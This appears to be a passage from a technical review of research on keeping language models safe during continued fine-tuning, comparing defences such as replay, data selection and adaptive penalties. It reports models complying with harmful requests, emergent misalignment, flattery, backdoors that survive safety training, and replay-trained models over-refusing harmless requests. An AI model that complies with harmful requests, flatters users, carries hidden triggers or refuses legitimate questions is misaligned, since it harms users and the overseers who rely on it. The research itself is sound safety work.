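Training on some harmless data makes a model refuse fewer harmful requests, for reasons unrelated to refusal. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, researchers fine-tuned models on different selections of 3,000 examples from the same harmless dataset. Qwen2.5-7B complied with 2.1% of harmful requests before this training. Afterwards, it complied with 18.4% when the examples had the steepest loss slopes, 12.7% when they were chosen at random, and 5.8% when their slopes were close to the median.

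The steepest examples tended to be questions with very short answers, whereas alignment training had taught the model to answer at length. Short answers don't contradict a rule against helping with crimes, so the forgetting was accidental, and leaving out those examples prevented much of it. In Qwen3-4B, a newer model trained on four tasks in a row, selecting examples this way reduced harmful compliance from 16.6% to 6.0%. The method doesn't require marking weights or storing safety data.

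Unlike harmless data, examples of the model complying with harmful requests teach the opposite of its safety training. *Unforgotten Safety* added such examples to the maths data and measured harmful compliance again. These tests covered only methods that had balanced safety and task success well on harmless data, so they did not include EWC.

| Protection | No harmful examples | 10% | 20% | 30% |
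|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 84.8% |
| Hidden-state matching | 2.8% | 2.7% | 55.6% | 59.9% |
| Replay of stored outputs | 0.5% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 4.8% |

Hidden-state matching collapsed somewhere between 10% and 20%. Its results at 10% call for some caution because the published figures for film reviews are the same with and without harmful examples (2.1% compliance and 94.5% accuracy), which would be a surprising coincidence. The collapse at 20% doesn't depend on those figures.

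Gradient projection also became less effective. On maths, harmful compliance rose from 0.9% with harmless data to 16.6% when a tenth of the examples were harmful. Removing the conflicting part of a training step is easy when the conflict is a side effect of learning maths, but much harder when the new examples directly teach the conflicting behaviour.

Replay held up because the model kept training on examples of refusal, so it did not have to retain the behavior from earlier training alone. Even with 50 stored examples instead of 250, compliance was 3.5% when a tenth of the data were harmful. An importance penalty adds no such examples, so there is little reason to expect EWC to do as well. Researchers have also shown repeatedly that people who try to remove a model's safeguards can often succeed.

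Another approach is to vary the strength of the penalty according to what the model is learning. Goel and colleagues add up the ordinary training loss and the KL divergence from the original model, with weights of 1 − β and β. For each batch of examples, a critic estimates the risk s on a scale from 0 to 1, and then

β = β_min + (β_max − β_min) × s.

If β ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, training is 90% ordinary on a harmless batch and 10% ordinary on a batch that the critic rates as extremely risky. The rest pulls the model towards its earlier outputs. The critic can be another language model or the simple classifier that reads internal activity.

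Goel and colleagues fine-tuned five models of three to eight billion weights on harmful examples. On average, the models complied with 97% of harmful requests after ordinary training and 5% with the adaptive penalty. An earlier method, constrained fine-tuning, reduced compliance to 9%, so most of the benefit did not require an adaptive penalty.

Adapting the penalty affects what the model can learn, so the results depend on the critic's accuracy. Suppose a hospital trains a model to discuss overdoses frankly with its doctors, after earlier safety training made the model evasive on the subject. A critic might rate those examples as dangerous, and the penalty would then block a change the hospital has good reason to want. A fixed importance penalty would also resist this change, but without any assessment of whether the change was desirable.

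### Penalties against emergent misalignment

Kaczér and colleagues tested several ways to prevent emergent misalignment during training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets of subtly bad answers about code, law, medicine and security. Ideally, a defence would let the model learn the narrow behaviour without changing how it answers other questions. A company may have good reason to teach a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code for security tests, and a defence that blocks it may also stop the model from learning harmless behaviours.

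The defences work as follows:

- **Output matching** penalises KL divergence from the original model on the new data.
- **Feature matching** penalises changes in internal activity at several layers.
- **Persona steering** adds an artificial "evil" pattern to the model's activity during training, so that training has less reason to produce one by changing the weights.
- **Inoculation prompting** tells the model during training that it is evil, for the same reason.
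- **Mixing in good data** adds ordinary helpful examples amounting to 5% of the dataset.

In the last method, the examples can be random or selected. To select them, Kaczér and colleagues compared how well aligned and misaligned models predicted each answer:

score = (misaligned loss − aligned loss) / aligned loss,

with a small constant added to the denominator. If the losses are 1.5 and 1.0, the score is about 0.5. High-scoring answers are ones that a misaligned model would be unlikely to give, so training on them opposes the change that the bad data would otherwise cause.

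The table averages the results over the four datasets.

| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers on the trained subject |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| Output matching | 1.6% | 19.2% |
| Feature matching | 18.8% | 36.0% |
| Persona steering | 0.8% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% |
| Random good data | 2.2% | 35.5% |
| Selected good data | 1.0% | 36.3% |

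Selected good data almost eliminated the broad misalignment while preserving what the narrow training taught. Output matching and persona steering also reduced misalignment on general questions, but they suppressed much of what the training was meant to teach. Feature matching had no effect on either measure. Its penalty may have been too weak, although Kaczér and colleagues tried several strengths. The figures come from single training runs, so small differences between the best methods mean little.

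Output matching also interfered with some new learning. When the researchers changed the meanings of arithmetic symbols, a model with ordinary training learned to solve 30–38% of the problems, while one with output matching solved 0–1%. On questions in Faroese, a language the model handled poorly, output matching did slightly better than ordinary training (45% against 42%). Output matching seems to interfere most when the right answer requires the model to abandon something it has already learned, as a correction to its values might.

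None of these defences scores individual weights, so it is unknown whether EWC could prevent emergent misalignment. The success of the selected data suggests that a model can keep its general behaviour while learning contrary behaviour in a narrow domain, if training keeps including examples of how to behave in other situations.

### What refusal rates leave out

A model that refuses every request never complies with a harmful one, so a low rate of harmful compliance doesn't show that a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. *Unforgotten Safety* therefore also measured how often models refused harmless requests that looked dangerous. After training on data with 10% harmful examples, unprotected models refused about 1% of these requests. Models trained with replay of stored outputs refused 9% to 16%, and those trained with hidden-state matching refused 1% to 3%. Replay was the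 more robust method against harmful data, but it made models more likely to refuse legitimate questions.

Automatic scoring can also misclassify an answer because of its wording. Wei and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it lacked typical refusal phrases, so an answer that apologized and then gave dangerous help could count as safe. *Preventing Safety Drift* describes the opposite case, in which a damaged model answers a harmful request with irrelevant steps for making soup, neither refusing nor doing what the person asked.

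DriftCheck has a related weakness, because a model could tell most of the harmless prompts from the harmful ones by topic alone. The harmless prompts include questions such as who discovered penicillin, while the harmful ones openly ask for help with violence or fraud. The test would show a severe loss of refusal, but not whether the model could still distinguish a nurse asking about a fatal dose from someone planning a murder.

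Other good behaviour doesn't always change along with refusal. In the experiments on selecting data, one version of Qwen2.5-7B complied with 8.4% of harmful requests and scored 50.2 on a test of truthfulness, while another complied at a similar rate, 10.2%, but scored only 42.5. Springer and colleagues therefore treat alignment as a set of separate skills, each of which can decline while the others remain.

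Kaczér and colleagues came closer to testing values, because they asked open-ended questions instead of making harmful requests. They used eight questions, each in three formats, and another language model judged the answers. But this measured what the model said in reply to a few prompts, not what it did when acting well meant giving something up. A test of honesty would need many different settings in which a lie would help the model finish its task and there is no dangerous request to refuse.

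Kaczér and colleagues' data selection gives another reason not to equate values with refusal. Many of the examples their method scored highest were refusals, and training on them made the model's answers to general questions less coherent. When they removed the refusals, misaligned answers fell from an average of 2.3% to 1.0%. Ordinary helpful answers preserved the model's general conduct better than refusals did.

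### Protecting mistakes

Importance scores measure how much each weight affects a model's behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is desirable. If a model has learned both to tell the truth about medicine and to flatter its users, weights that strongly affect either behaviour will get high scores.

The penalty then limits corrections as much as harmful changes. In the earlier two-weight example, a weight with an importance score of 4 moved only a fifth of the way towards the best value for the new task. If that weight contributed to flattery and the new task was meant to remove it, four-fifths of the distance would remain. Developers could lower λ to allow the correction, but this would also weaken the protection on honesty.

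Researchers who study forgetting usually avoid this problem by assuming that the original model already behaves as it should. Springer and colleagues assume for their main proofs that it matches the developer's aims exactly, and Kaczér and colleagues assume that the model they compare against is aligned. These assumptions are sensible for studying how good behaviour gets lost. But a developer deciding what to protect has a model with both good and bad habits, and may not yet know about all of the bad ones.

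Hidden flaws can persist even without a penalty. Kaczér and colleagues cite Hubinger and others (2024), who studied back-doors, bad behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger, and found that some survived several kinds of safety training. If a developer calculated importance scores from data that happened to include the trigger, the penalty could make such a flaw even harder to remove.

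Calculating the scores only from answers that people had checked would help, because weights used only for flattery would then score close to zero. This would work less well for weights that serve both honesty and flattery, and the overlap that Ponkshe and colleagues found suggests there may be many such weights. Huszár's separate penalties, described earlier, would let a developer drop the penalty for an entire outdated stage of training, but not for one mistaken habit learned during it.

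Replay can also preserve mistakes, especially if it stores the old model's outputs. But before the next round of training, a person can read the stored examples and rewrite any answer that flatters the user, which isn't possible with a list of seven billion importance scores.
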